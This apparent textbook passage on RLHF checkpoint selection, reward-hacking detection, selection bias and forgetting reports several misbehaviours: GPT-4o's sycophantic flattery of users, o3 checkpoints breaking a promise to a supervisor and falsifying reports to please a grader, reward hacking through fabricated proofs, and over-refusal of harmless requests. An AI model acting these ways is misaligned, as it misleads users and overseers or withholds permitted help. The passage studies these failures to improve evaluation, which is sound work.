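Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, search for unusual outputs inside the reward model. They train a special kind of reward model, InfoRM, to compress each answer into a list of numbers that retains what predicts human preferences and discards other details. They then run answers from the starting model and the policy through it. With s for the list from one of the policy's answers, and μ and Σ for the mean and covariance of the starting model's lists, the squared Mahalanobis distance is

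D² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ).

This distance accounts for how much each number normally varies. Suppose the list contains two uncorrelated numbers with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. An answer that differs from the mean by 2 in the first number has a D² of 4, which is unremarkable. A difference of 0.5 in the second gives a D² of 25, which would be extremely rare in the starting model's answers.

If the starting model's answers are roughly normally distributed, D² follows a chi-squared distribution, so each answer from the policy can be given a p-value. Miao and colleagues track the share of answers with a p-value below 0.01, which would be about 1 percent for a policy identical to the starting model. In runs with ordinary reward models, the share stayed low at first and then rose sharply, and the flagged answers included some that GPT-4 had labelled as hacks. The researchers propose using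 this rise as a signal for early stopping.

The pattern appeared across four language models and 15 datasets, but only when the distances were calculated with InfoRM. In a standard reward model, the outliers were more scattered and did not reliably correspond to hacks. *InfoRM* (2024), which tracked how far clusters of the policy's answers lay from the starting model's, reported the same limitation. A developer who trains the policy against a standard reward model would therefore also have to train InfoRM to use this alarm.

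A large distance shows that an answer is unusual for the starting model, not that it is bad. GPT-4 checked for excessive caution, irrelevant answers and long or repetitive text, all of which may differ visibly from the starting model's answers. A real improvement could also produce outliers if the starting model rarely answered that way, while a shortcut that was already common in its answers might produce none. The developer should therefore read some of the flagged answers before ending a run because the share has risen.

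## Choosing which checkpoint to keep

After a stopping rule ends the run, the developer still has to choose one of the saved checkpoints. The decision to stop can use only the scores so far, but the developer can choose a checkpoint after seeing the whole curve. The developer can also test each candidate more thoroughly at that point, for instance by running longer benchmarks or collecting human ratings for the best few. If the program saves checkpoints often enough, stopping late wastes computing time but doesn't harm the final model.

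*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes three such cases from the Allen Institute for AI. The team used verifiable rewards in the last stage of training models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. The runs took between 46 and 65 hours, the largest on 256 GPUs. Each time, the team kept a checkpoint from before the run ended.

### The common rules

Keeping the last checkpoint requires no evaluation, and it suits runs in which quality is still rising or has levelled off. It is a poor rule for overoptimized runs. In Raychev and colleagues' overoptimized runs, for example, policies lost an average of 60 to 130 Elo points between their peak and final checkpoints.

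Choosing the checkpoint with the highest training reward tends to select an overoptimized policy, because the proxy reward usually keeps rising as the policy overoptimizes. Using the same reward model to score answers to validation prompts would probably lead to the same choice. Both rules are more useful with verifiable rewards, although the validation score requires generating extra answers from every checkpoint.

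A benchmark average avoids the reward model's errors, but the choice of checkpoint then depends on which benchmarks the developer includes. Lambert and colleagues evaluated their 8-billion-parameter model every 100 steps and kept the checkpoint that did best overall on MATH, a set of competition problems, and IFEval, a test of precise instruction-following. Some runs reached 84.8 percent on IFEval, above the released model's 82.4 percent, but tended to do worse on other tests.

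A plain average of benchmark scores also gives more weight to skills with more benchmarks. The suite for the base model in *Olmo 3* has seven coding benchmarks and three mathematics benchmarks, so averaging all ten would give coding more than twice the weight of mathematics. The Olmo team instead averages scores within groups of similar benchmarks. It also drops noisy benchmarks or tests more examples on them.

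### Averaging the weights

A developer can also combine several checkpoints into a new model by averaging each weight:

θ̄ = (θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θₘ) / m,

where θᵢ is the list of weights in checkpoint i. The new model costs no more to run than any one of the originals.

Averaging the weights of several checkpoints can help when random variation in the updates has pushed them in different directions. If the loss rises with the square of the distance from the best weights, and each checkpoint is off by an independent random amount, averaging m checkpoints divides the expected excess loss by m. Consecutive checkpoints share much of their error, so real gains are smaller.

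Averaging checkpoints doesn't correct steady drift. If the weights move in a straight line at a constant pace, the average of the checkpoints from steps 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 is the checkpoint from step 3,000. If quality peaked at step 1,500, all three are past the peak and so is their average.

The Olmo team merged checkpoints at several stages before reinforcement learning. In midtraining, which follows the main pretraining stage, it trained two copies of the 32-billion-parameter model in parallel on 100 billion tokens each and merged them. It also merged checkpoints in the next stage, which prepared the model for long documents, and after supervised fine-tuning. None of this shows that merging helps in a run against a reward model, so a developer should treat the merged model as one more candidate to evaluate.

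### Uncertainty-guided selection

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models*, propose a rule that uses only the training log. They expect performance on the hardest questions to predict how well a policy will do on new ones, and they identify hard questions by the policy's own uncertainty. For an answer a with T tokens, the uncertainty is

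u(a) = −(1/T) Σ log π(aₜ | question and earlier tokens),

which is large when the policy gave its own tokens low probabilities.

To score a checkpoint, the method averages u over the eight answers to each question from the last 100 training steps. It then selects the most uncertain few percent of questions and averages the rewards for their answers. The developer keeps the checkpoint with the highest score. Training already computes the probabilities and rewards, so the method doesn't need to generate more answers.

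The score is based on only 24 questions, the hardest 3 percent of the 800 in the 100 steps (8 per step). At a pass rate of 30 percent, its standard error is between 3 and 9 percentage points, depending on how correlated the eight answers to each question are. Each checkpoint is also scored on different questions, so one may score higher because its questions were easier.

Nguyen and colleagues trained three models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters on three sets of mathematics problems, with three random seeds for each combination. Each run lasted 1,000 steps and produced ten checkpoints. The table shows the accuracy of the chosen checkpoints, averaged over the nine combinations of model and training set:

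| Rule | MATH-500 | Minerva Math | OlympiadBench | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest training reward | 38.3 | 5.8 | 10.0 | 19.6 |
| Highest validation reward | 38.2 | 6.3 | 9.6 | 19.8 |
| Highest reward on the best-scoring few percent | 38.1 | 6.5 | 9.8 | 20.1 |
| Last checkpoint | 37.6 | 6.7 | 10.1 | 20.4 |
| Uncertainty-guided | 39.1 | 6.7 | 10.5 | 23.1 |

The new rule has the best average on three benchmarks and ties on the fourth, but its gains are often no larger than the variation between seeds. It beat the last checkpoint by more than the larger of their two standard deviations in only ten of the 36 combinations of model, training set and benchmark. Five of those ten were on MATH-500, where the new rule had an unfair advantage because the researchers had also used that benchmark to choose the percentage of questions to keep.

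The gain on AMC 2023 is less likely to be seed noise, because the rule beat the last checkpoint in eight of the nine combinations. But AMC 2023 has at most 50 problems, so the average gain of 2.8 points is about one problem, and all nine combinations were tested on the same problems.

In an ablation with the smallest model, a window of 10 steps worked about as well as one of 100. If the share of questions stayed at 3 percent, the shorter window left only two or three questions to score each checkpoint. A score from so few questions is mostly noise, so the choice of checkpoint may have mattered little in that experiment.

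The method also depends on a reliable reward. With a preference reward model, a policy that had found a trick for scoring well on hard prompts would look like one that had learned to answer them.

### How much the choice matters in supervised fine-tuning

The best evidence on how much choosing a checkpoint can improve results comes from supervised fine-tuning. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Chang, Zhang and Wu, 2026) examined 1,038 checkpoints from 75 completed runs of models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The median gap between a run's best and worst checkpoints was 3.5 percentage points, which makes careful selection look worthwhile.

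They then compared three ways of choosing. One picks the checkpoint that answers the most validation questions correctly. Another finds the most common answer to each question across all checkpoints and picks the checkpoint that gives it most often, which requires no answer key. The third picks the lowest validation loss, meaning the checkpoint that gives the reference answers the highest probability. The table shows how the chosen checkpoint compared with the last one on separate test questions, in percentage points with 95 percent confidence intervals:

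| Choose by | Mathematics, 60 runs | Common sense, 12 new runs |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | +0.01 (−0.33 to +0.35) | +0.09 (−0.06 to +0.22) |
| Agreement with other checkpoints | +0.15 (−0.08 to +0.37) | +0.12 (−0.03 to +0.28) |
| Validation loss | −0.70 (−1.37 to −0.09) | −0.96 (−1.38 to −0.26) |

Choosing a checkpoint by validation loss was worse than keeping the last one. The other two rules clearly beat validation loss, but neither clearly beat keeping the last checkpoint. A new rule compared only with validation loss could therefore show a gain that a developer would also get by keeping the last checkpoint.

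Larger validation sets led to better checkpoint choices. When checkpoints were chosen by correct answers, going from 32 validation examples to just over 300 raised test accuracy by 0.32 points in mathematics, and going from 32 to 1,024 raised it by 0.87 points in the common-sense runs. Subtracting these gains from the table's first row shows that choosing with only 32 examples was worse than keeping the last checkpoint, by about 0.3 points in mathematics and 0.8 points in the common-sense runs.

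These runs imitated reference answers, so the policy had no reward model to exploit. When a run against a reward model has passed its peak, the last checkpoint may be much worse than an earlier one, and even a noisy measurement can identify a better checkpoint.

### When the obvious measure misleads

In one agent experiment, validation loss gave the same signal for two runs whose accuracy moved in opposite directions. In *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model to answer questions about images by using search tools. They made several edited versions of the training examples. For L1, they removed unproductive tool calls. For L2a, they also merged parallel searches and rewrote the reasoning around them.

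| Step | L1 loss | L1 accuracy | L2a loss | L2a accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.645 | 47.9% | 0.649 | 47.7% |
| 600 | 0.644 | 50.0% | 0.648 | 47.7% |
| 800 | 0.695 | 46.5% | 0.700 | 47.9% |
| 1,396 (loss at 1,350) | 0.744 | 45.1% | 0.750 | 48.1% |

Loss was lowest at step 600 in both runs. That was the best checkpoint for L1, but L2a's accuracy was highest at the end. Chen and colleagues conclude that developers should choose by task accuracy when training on merged examples. However, the evidence that choosing by loss gave a worse checkpoint is weak. L2a's accuracy was only 0.4 points lower at step 600 than at the end, and with about 1,100 test questions the average accuracy has a standard error of about 1.4 points. The table better supports the narrower conclusion that a large rise in loss need not mean a fall in accuracy.

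Task accuracy can also mislead if the chosen checkpoint will undergo more training. In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter model on examples of reasoning with a code tool, then started reinforcement learning from the checkpoints at epochs 1, 8 and 16. The epoch 16 checkpoint solved more problems on the first attempt than the epoch 8 checkpoint. But the reinforcement learning runs from epochs 1 and 16 eventually collapsed, while the run from epoch 8 remained usable.

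The epoch-1 model called the tool often but had not learned to use it well. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the epoch-16 model had begun to copy accidental features of its teacher's answers. In the epoch-16 model's reinforcement learning run, the token probabilities computed by the generation software and the training software differed roughly five times as much as in the epoch-8 run. The researchers recommend choosing a checkpoint by response length and by the share of problems the model solves at least once in several attempts. Three starting points are too few to show how reliable these measures are, but they show that the best checkpoint to release may be a poor starting model for the next stage.

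### Why the winning score is too high

Choosing the checkpoint with the highest score also introduces selection bias, so that score tends to be too high. A measured score is the true score plus an error, and a checkpoint is more likely to be chosen when its error is positive.

Suppose a run has ten checkpoints with the same true accuracy, and each measurement has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard error of 1.5 points. A test of about 1,000 questions gives roughly this precision when accuracy is near two thirds. Let Φ(z) be the probability that a single error is below z standard errors. The probability that all ten are below z is Φ(z)¹⁰. Differentiating gives the density of the largest error, so its average is

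∫ z · 10 φ(z) Φ(z)⁹ dz ≈ 1.54 standard errors,

where φ is the normal density. The best score is therefore about 1.54 × 1.5 = 2.3 points too high on average, even though the choice has gained nothing. The bias grows slowly with the number of candidates:

| Equally good checkpoints | Average largest error (standard errors) | Bias with a standard error of 1.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.8 |
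| 4 | 1.03 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.3 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 2.8 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 3.4 |

Four times as many questions would halve the bias.

Real checkpoints differ in quality, so choosing the best score usually brings some real improvement as well. If true accuracies are normally distributed with standard deviation τ, the standard error is σ, and c is the multiplier from the table's middle column, then

expected real gain over an average checkpoint = c · τ² / √(τ² + σ²)

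expected overstatement = c · σ² / √(τ² + σ²).

If the true accuracy of ten checkpoints has a standard deviation (τ) of 1.5 points, and the measurement error has a standard deviation (σ) of 1.5 points too, the checkpoint with the highest score is on average 1.6 points more accurate than the mean checkpoint, and its score is another 1.6 points too high. If τ is only 0.5 points, the real gain is 0.2 points and the score is 2.2 points too high.

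Testing all checkpoints on the same questions reduces the bias, because an unusually easy set of questions raises every score. If the errors have a correlation of ρ, the bias for equally good checkpoints is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.75 halves the bias, from 2.3 points to about 1.2.

Selection bias can also distort comparisons between methods. Chen and colleagues chose L1's best checkpoint from four candidates, using the same four benchmarks on which they reported its accuracy. They tested only one checkpoint of the model trained on unedited examples. L1 scored 1.7 points higher, but if its four checkpoints had been equally good, with independent errors, the best score would have been about 1.4 points too high, so L1's true advantage may be much smaller.

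The same bias can affect public rankings. On Chatbot Arena, visitors compare answers from two anonymous models, and a statistical model turns their votes into ratings. According to a summary in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), some companies privately tested many versions of a model there and published only the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) points out that this violates the rating method's assumption of unbiased sampling, and simulates how the expected best score changes with up to 50 private versions. If 50 equally good versions had ratings with standard errors of 10 points, the highest rating would be about 22 points too high.

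### Choosing on one set and reporting on another

The remedy is to choose the checkpoint using one set of questions and report its score on a separate set. Any luck that raised its score on the first set won't carry over to the second.

Chang and colleagues measured the difference by repeatedly splitting their test questions in half. They chose the checkpoint that was most accurate on one half, then compared it with the last checkpoint on each half. The chosen checkpoint was 1.33 points better on the half used to choose it and 0.05 points better on the other, so almost all of the apparent gain came from selection bias.

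Tian, Tang and Wu (2026), in *Learning after Execution with Action-Specific Credit*, followed this procedure for a model that writes code to redraw images. They split 1,095 new examples into a set of 150 for choosing a checkpoint and comparing design options, and a set of 945 for the final results. They used the small set to choose the checkpoint from step 100, and 92.7 percent of the programs that checkpoint wrote for the large set ran successfully.

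The unequal split makes sense. At that success rate, the standard error is about 2.1 points with 150 examples and 0.8 with 945. Noise in the small set can lead to a worse choice of checkpoint but can't inflate the final score, which the large set measures more precisely.

Testing on new questions of the same kind removes selection bias, but it can't show whether a model has learned habits that help only on that kind of question. Lambert and colleagues therefore assembled two suites that covered the same skills with different benchmarks. They used one, the development suite, to guide their work and did not look at scores on the other, the unseen suite, until they had finished. They also designed the question formats for each suite separately.

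| Skill | Development suite | Unseen suite |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | MMLU, PopQA, TruthfulQA | MMLU-Pro, GPQA |
| Reasoning | BIG-Bench Hard, DROP | AGIEval English |
| Mathematics | MATH, GSM8K | DeepMind Mathematics |
| Coding | HumanEval, HumanEval+ | BigCodeBench |
| Instructions and chat | IFEval, AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval-OOD, HREF |
| Safety | six tests | none |

The separation covers every decision the team made, including its choices of data, algorithm, settings and checkpoints. Each of these can favour lucky results on the development suite. For the 8-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning raised the development average from 64.4 to 64.8. The team chose the checkpoint using two of the benchmarks in that average, so such a small gain needs confirmation on other tests. The safety scores also lack this check because there was no unseen safety test.

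Whether a benchmark counts as unseen depends on how the team has used it. BIG-Bench Hard was a development benchmark for Tülu 3, but the Olmo team held it out while building the Olmo 3 base model, along with MMLU-Pro, DeepMind Mathematics and a coding test. The team did not run any of the four on the base model before releasing it. Once a team uses its score on an unseen benchmark to choose between checkpoints, that benchmark becomes part of its development suite, and the team needs a new unseen benchmark for its next final result.

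## Losses that the stopping measure does not show

A separate test set can confirm that a checkpoint's gain is real, but only for the abilities the test covers. A run can meet its stopping condition with an accurate score while the model gets worse at an ability the test doesn't cover.

The stopping measure can fail to show a lost ability because the reward never scored that ability. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward as a compressed version of what developers want, which gives the same score to outputs that differ in ways it leaves out. For example, a reward based only on the final answer gives a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same score if both end correctly. Training then does nothing to stop the policy from drifting from valid proofs to fabricated arguments.

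Over-refusal is a familiar example. Lambert recalls that several chat models released in 2023 turned down harmless requests. When a user asked how to kill a Linux process, which means ending a running program, one model declined to harm processes "or any other living being". A safety test that counts only refusals of dangerous requests can't detect this problem, and researchers later built benchmarks that can. Lambert adds that the developers' data guidelines and system prompts contributed to these refusals along with RLHF.

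An average can also hide a loss. Suppose a developer tracks the mean score on ten tests. Nine scores rise by about 1.1 points and the tenth falls by 5, so the mean rises by 0.5 points and the run continues. If each change has a standard error of 1.5 points, each of the nine gains is smaller than its standard error, while the loss is more than three times its standard error and is the clearest change in the results.

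Finally, the test may share the reward's bias. In one of the CHERRL runs, Arena-Hard did not detect the damage from self-praise, possibly for this reason.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Lambert describes an exchange in which a user said they felt like both a god and a prophet, and the model called this incredibly powerful.

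OpenAI published two accounts of what had gone wrong. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blames too much focus on short-term feedback. The second, more detailed account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably made the sycophancy worse because they can favour agreeable answers.

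A modest change in the weights on the reward signals can reverse an incentive. In a hypothetical example, the primary signal subtracts 1 point for a flattering answer and user ratings add 2. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, flattery lowers the reward by 0.7 points. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it raises the reward by 0.2 points, and training starts to encourage it.

Before the launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations, including those of behaviour, generally looked good. The small number of users who tried the new version in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and didn't explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but its release process didn't include a test for sycophancy. It weighed the testers' impressions against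 the positive results and chose to launch, which it later called "the wrong call".

The A/B tests were weak evidence against sycophancy because they relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the new reward signal. Flattery that earns a thumbs-up in training will probably earn one in the test too. The testers' impressions were vaguer, but they didn't depend on those ratings.

OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment and published no experiment that separates the effects of the changes. It also didn't report how sycophancy changed during training. The case shows how a release process can miss a loss, but not whether using an earlier checkpoint would have avoided that loss.

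OpenAI promised to let problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality block a launch, even when the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B results looked good. It also planned to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early, and explain known limitations even for small updates. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a critical commentary, objects that a sycophancy test won't catch the next failure nobody has thought to test for. It calls for testing everything in the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. Letting testers' doubts block a launch partly answers the objection, because people can notice problems that no test covers.

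### The alignment tax and forgetting

A loss of general ability from this kind of training is often called an alignment tax. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues reported one in 2022, when RLHF made InstructGPT worse than GPT-3 on several public benchmarks, including tests of reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. Their remedy was to add a term to the KL-penalized reward:

γ E[ log π(z) ],

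where z is a passage from the original pretraining data and γ sets the weight of the new term. The policy now also gains by continuing to predict ordinary text well. This greatly reduced the losses without lowering labellers' preference for the model, although some losses remained. Strengthening the KL penalty instead lowered the reward and did not fully restore the benchmark scores.

Newer comparisons suggest that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) used both methods, with many different settings, to train a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, then tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. As the new skill improved, scores on those benchmarks stayed nearly level with reinforcement learning but fell with supervised fine-tuning, most sharply when the new skill was mathematics.

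Shenfeld and colleagues found that KL on the new task predicts how much a model forgets. A developer can measure this KL without knowing which old abilities are at risk. The strongest evidence comes from a small image classifier trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, and then fine-tuned only to tell odd digits from even ones. A quadratic curve in KL explained 96 percent of the variation in how much the classifier forgot about clothing, while the size of the weight changes explained at most 58 percent. When the researchers used supervised fine-tuning with the correct labels that required the smallest KL, the classifier forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning.

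For language models the figure was 71 percent. Lambert quotes only the higher figure in the textbook, which makes the relationship look stronger than it is for the models that most developers train. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, in tests on four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They attribute this to training on the policy's own outputs. Removing the KL penalty made little difference, except for the Llama models trained to follow instructions. Their measure of forgetting is an average over the other tasks, so it could hide a large loss on one of them.

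The KL in *RL's Razor* runs in the opposite direction from the one in a training log. It averages over the starting model's outputs:

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = E[ log π₀(y|x) − log π(y|x) ].

If the policy drops half of the starting model's answers, the usual KL may be only 0.69 nats, but the reverse KL, which is measured on the starting model's answers, is infinite. In the classifier experiment, the two directions predicted forgetting almost equally well, at 96 and 93 percent. Tracking the reverse KL also takes little compute, because the developer generates a set of answers from the starting model once and then only computes their probabilities under each checkpoint.

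Both studies used rewards for correct answers, not a preference reward model. KL is accurate enough to help a developer decide when to rerun the full set of benchmarks, but not to replace them.

### Losing the ability to decline a question

A small KL doesn't mean that the model has kept behaviour the reward discourages. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward converges to the policy closest to the starting model among those that always pass. If every distribution over answers is possible, this policy keeps the starting model's correct answers, in the same proportions, and drops everything else. Suppose the starting model answers a question correctly 50 percent of the time, answers wrongly 30 percent of the time, and says "I don't know" the other 20 percent. The closest policy that always passes has a KL of log 2, or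 0.69 nats, from the starting model, and it never says "I don't know".

That would be harmless if the model still declined questions that have no answer. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) tested this in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They used PPO to train four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, and told the models to reply "I don't know" when they did not know the answer. A correct answer scored 1 point, while a wrong answer or a refusal scored 0. A guess that is right with probability p therefore scores p on average, so refusing never scores higher than guessing.

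Refusals of unanswerable questions fell in all four models. For one 7-billion-parameter model, the refusal rate on unanswerable word problems dropped from 30 to 8 percent. The reward came from a rule that scored answers correctly, so the cause wasn't an error in a learned reward model. The models got no credit on the training problems for knowing when to decline.

Shi and colleagues then replaced 10 percent of the training problems with unanswerable versions, for which only a refusal earned the point. Another language model made these versions, for instance by deleting a necessary fact. The table compares training without and with them:

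| Model | Refused unanswerable word problems | Refused unanswerable factual questions | Correct on GSM8K | Correct on AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% | 57% → 47% |

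The remedy worked well for the three larger models, with a modest loss of accuracy. The AMC 2023 figures are hard to interpret because the test has only 40 problems, and the largest drop came in the model that had barely learned to refuse word problems.

The right share of unanswerable problems depends on how well the policy can recognize them. If it can't tell them from answerable problems, then at a 10 percent share, refusing gets an average reward of 0.1 and guessing gets 0.9p, where p is the policy's chance of solving the problem if it is answerable. Refusing therefore gets more reward when p is below about 11 percent. At a 50 percent share, such a policy would get the most reward by refusing everything. In the experiments, a 50 percent share lowered Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on answerable problems from about 55 to 45 percent. Some of the unanswerable problems were also mislabelled.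 Two of the researchers reviewed a sample of the edited problems, and about 13 percent failed.

The remedy may have made the model refuse factual questions that it could have answered. The study couldn't detect this loss because all its factual questions were unanswerable, and its answerable questions covered mathematics and some physics. A model that refuses 99 percent of unanswerable factual questions may have learned to recognize them, or it may also refuse many answerable ones. A developer who guards against a loss of refusals therefore also needs to test answerable questions from the same field.

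A stopping rule based on mathematics accuracy would not have revealed that models trained without any unanswerable problems almost never declined to answer. These models usually had the highest accuracy or came close to it, so a developer choosing by accuracy would often have preferred them.

### Pleasing the grader

Models can also change in ways that ordinary test scores don't show. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a joint study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for one such change. They studied reward-seeking, which they define as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. When the grader rewards what the developer wants, a model that aims to please the grader gives the same answers as one that aims to do what the developer intended.

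To tell them apart, the researchers changed what the model believed. They fine-tuned two copies of a checkpoint on invented documents such as news articles, memos and academic papers. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded a certain behaviour and OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. The measure is

gap = (rate of the behaviour when the grader wants it) − (rate when leadership wants it).

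A large positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, before any safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish a coding task. The early checkpoint broke its promise 40 percent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24 percent when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For the late checkpoint, the figures were 87 and 9 percent, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A second test, on falsifying reports, showed the same pattern.

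An ordinary honesty test could easily have missed this, because promise-breaking fell from 24 to 9 percent between the early and late checkpoints among copies that believed the grader rewarded honesty. A model that assumes an honesty test rewards honesty could score better on it while its honesty comes to depend more on the grader.

The researchers also measured harmless habits, such as a preference for single or double quotation marks in code. Over four checkpoints and 14 coding evaluations, the average gap in favour of the grader grew, while the gap in conflicts between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed much less. The increase was smaller and sometimes uncertain on two of the four main evaluations.

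The researchers checked the method by training models to please one known party and testing whether the method identified that party. It mostly did, but on three of four evaluations it failed to show that a model trained to please users put users ahead of the grader. The method also gave a gap of 86 percentage points for an open model that other researchers had trained to exploit its rewards, compared with 33 for the original model.

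The trend comes from a single training run, and later safety training could have changed the result. But the measure provides information about reward-seeking that a held-out score can't. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a summary on OpenAI's alignment blog, recommends auditing checkpoints for reward-seeking during training but doesn't propose a level at which to stop. Each comparison requires fine-tuning two copies of the checkpoint, and the study of coding habits used 36 copies per checkpoint, so such an audit suits a few widely spaced checkpoints better than every evaluation.

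### A condition on every guarded ability

A developer who knows which abilities matter can protect them with a compound condition. A checkpoint qualifies only if the target improves and every guarded ability stays within a set margin of the starting model's score. To allow for measurement error, the developer applies the margin to the lower end of a confidence interval:

change − 1.64 × standard error > −margin.

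The factor 1.64 gives a one-sided 95 percent bound. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test, and its margin is the largest loss the developer would accept.

With a margin of 2 points, a measured change of −0.5 with a standard error of 0.5 passes, because the lower bound is −1.3. The same change with a standard error of 1.5 fails, because the lower bound is −3.0. A rule based only on finding a statistically significant decline would pass both, and would be easier to pass with a smaller test. The non-inferiority test requires evidence that any loss is smaller than the margin, so a developer can't pass it by collecting too little data.

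Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, used a simpler compound condition for models that control a simulated robot arm. Their aim was to stop the robot from performing one prohibited task while preserving its other skills. They trained by imitation, without a reward model, but the condition would work in the same way for a policy trained against one. A checkpoint qualified if

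- the robot completed the prohibited task in at most 10 percent of attempts, and
- its success rate on permitted tasks had fallen by at most ten percentage points.

Among the qualifying checkpoints, the researchers kept the one with the highest success on permitted tasks, choosing the earlier one in a tie. If none qualified, they applied the same ranking to checkpoints that met only the first requirement. They used this fallback for one comparison method, which had no qualifying checkpoint for three of the four tasks in one group. Its average success on permitted tasks there fell from 94 percent before training to 77 percent. A developer preparing a release might prefer to keep the starting model when no checkpoint qualifies.

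The condition used measured rates instead of confidence bounds, and the samples were small. With ten attempts at the prohibited task, a checkpoint could pass with one success. A robot with a true success rate of 30 percent would pass about 15 percent of the time. The second requirement also used an average over nine permitted tasks, so a robot could lose 90 percentage points on one task and still pass if the other eight stayed the same. A separate margin for each task would prevent this but would require many more attempts per task.

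The test situation also mattered. Liu and colleagues selected checkpoints using attempts from the normal starting position. In one group of tasks, three comparison methods produced robots that never completed the prohibited task from that position. When these robots took over from the original robot partway through an attempt, they completed the prohibited task about a third of the time. Selecting checkpoints this way resembles testing a language model's refusals only at the start of a conversation. In a later check on physical accidents such as dropped objects, the researchers did use confidence intervals. The intervals ruled out an increase of ten percentage points or more in all but one comparison, which the researchers called inconclusive.

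### The cost of guarding many abilities

Each extra test makes it more likely that chance will stop a healthy run. If an alarm has a 5 percent chance of going off when an ability hasn't changed, 20 independent alarms produce at least one false alarm with probability

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64 percent,

and that is for a single evaluation. Setting each alarm at 0.25 percent brings the total back to about 5 percent. The alarms then miss more real losses. An alarm at 5 percent detects a loss of three standard errors 91 percent of the time, and one at 0.25 percent detects it only 58 percent of the time.

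Requiring a checkpoint to pass many non-inferiority tests can reject one that has lost nothing. If any ability has fallen by its full margin, the checkpoint has at most a 5 percent chance of passing, however many other tests there are. But a checkpoint with no losses must also pass every test. If it has an 80 percent chance of passing each of 20 independent tests, it has only about a 1 percent chance of passing them all.

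Larger tests solve this problem, but they can require thousands of questions. Suppose the margin is 2 percentage points and the checkpoint is as accurate overall as the starting model, but only one of them is right on 10 percent of questions. A single test then needs about 1,550 questions to give the checkpoint an 80 percent chance of passing. For the checkpoint to have the same chance of passing all 20 tests, each test needs about 3,900 questions.

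Few developers can run non-inferiority tests at every evaluation, but they can use alarms with strict thresholds to detect large losses during the run and save the non-inferiority tests for the few checkpoints that might be released. It also helps to test only the abilities whose loss would block a release, and to choose the margins before seeing any results. A margin of 2 percentage points may be reasonable for a mathematics benchmark, but on a safety test that the starting model fails 1 percent of the time, it would allow the failure rate to triple.

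## Testing whether the final model is better than the starting one

After choosing a checkpoint and testing it for lost abilities, the developer has to find out whether people prefer its answers to the starting model's. The developer can't answer this with scores from the training run, having used those scores in deciding when to end the run and which checkpoint to keep. A confirmatory test uses prompts that weren't used in those decisions and an analysis chosen in advance.

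### The test step by step

1. The developer draws prompts at random from the kind of requests the model will receive, leaving out any that served for training, stopping or choosing a checkpoint.
2. Each model answers every prompt once, with the settings planned for release.
3. A random draw for each prompt decides which answer appears first. The developer removes anything that would identify the model.
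4. A judge who doesn't know which model wrote which answer picks the better one. A tie counts as half a win for each model.
5. The developer computes the new model's win rate w over n comparisons and a 95 percent confidence interval:

w ± 1.96 √( w(1 − w)/n ).

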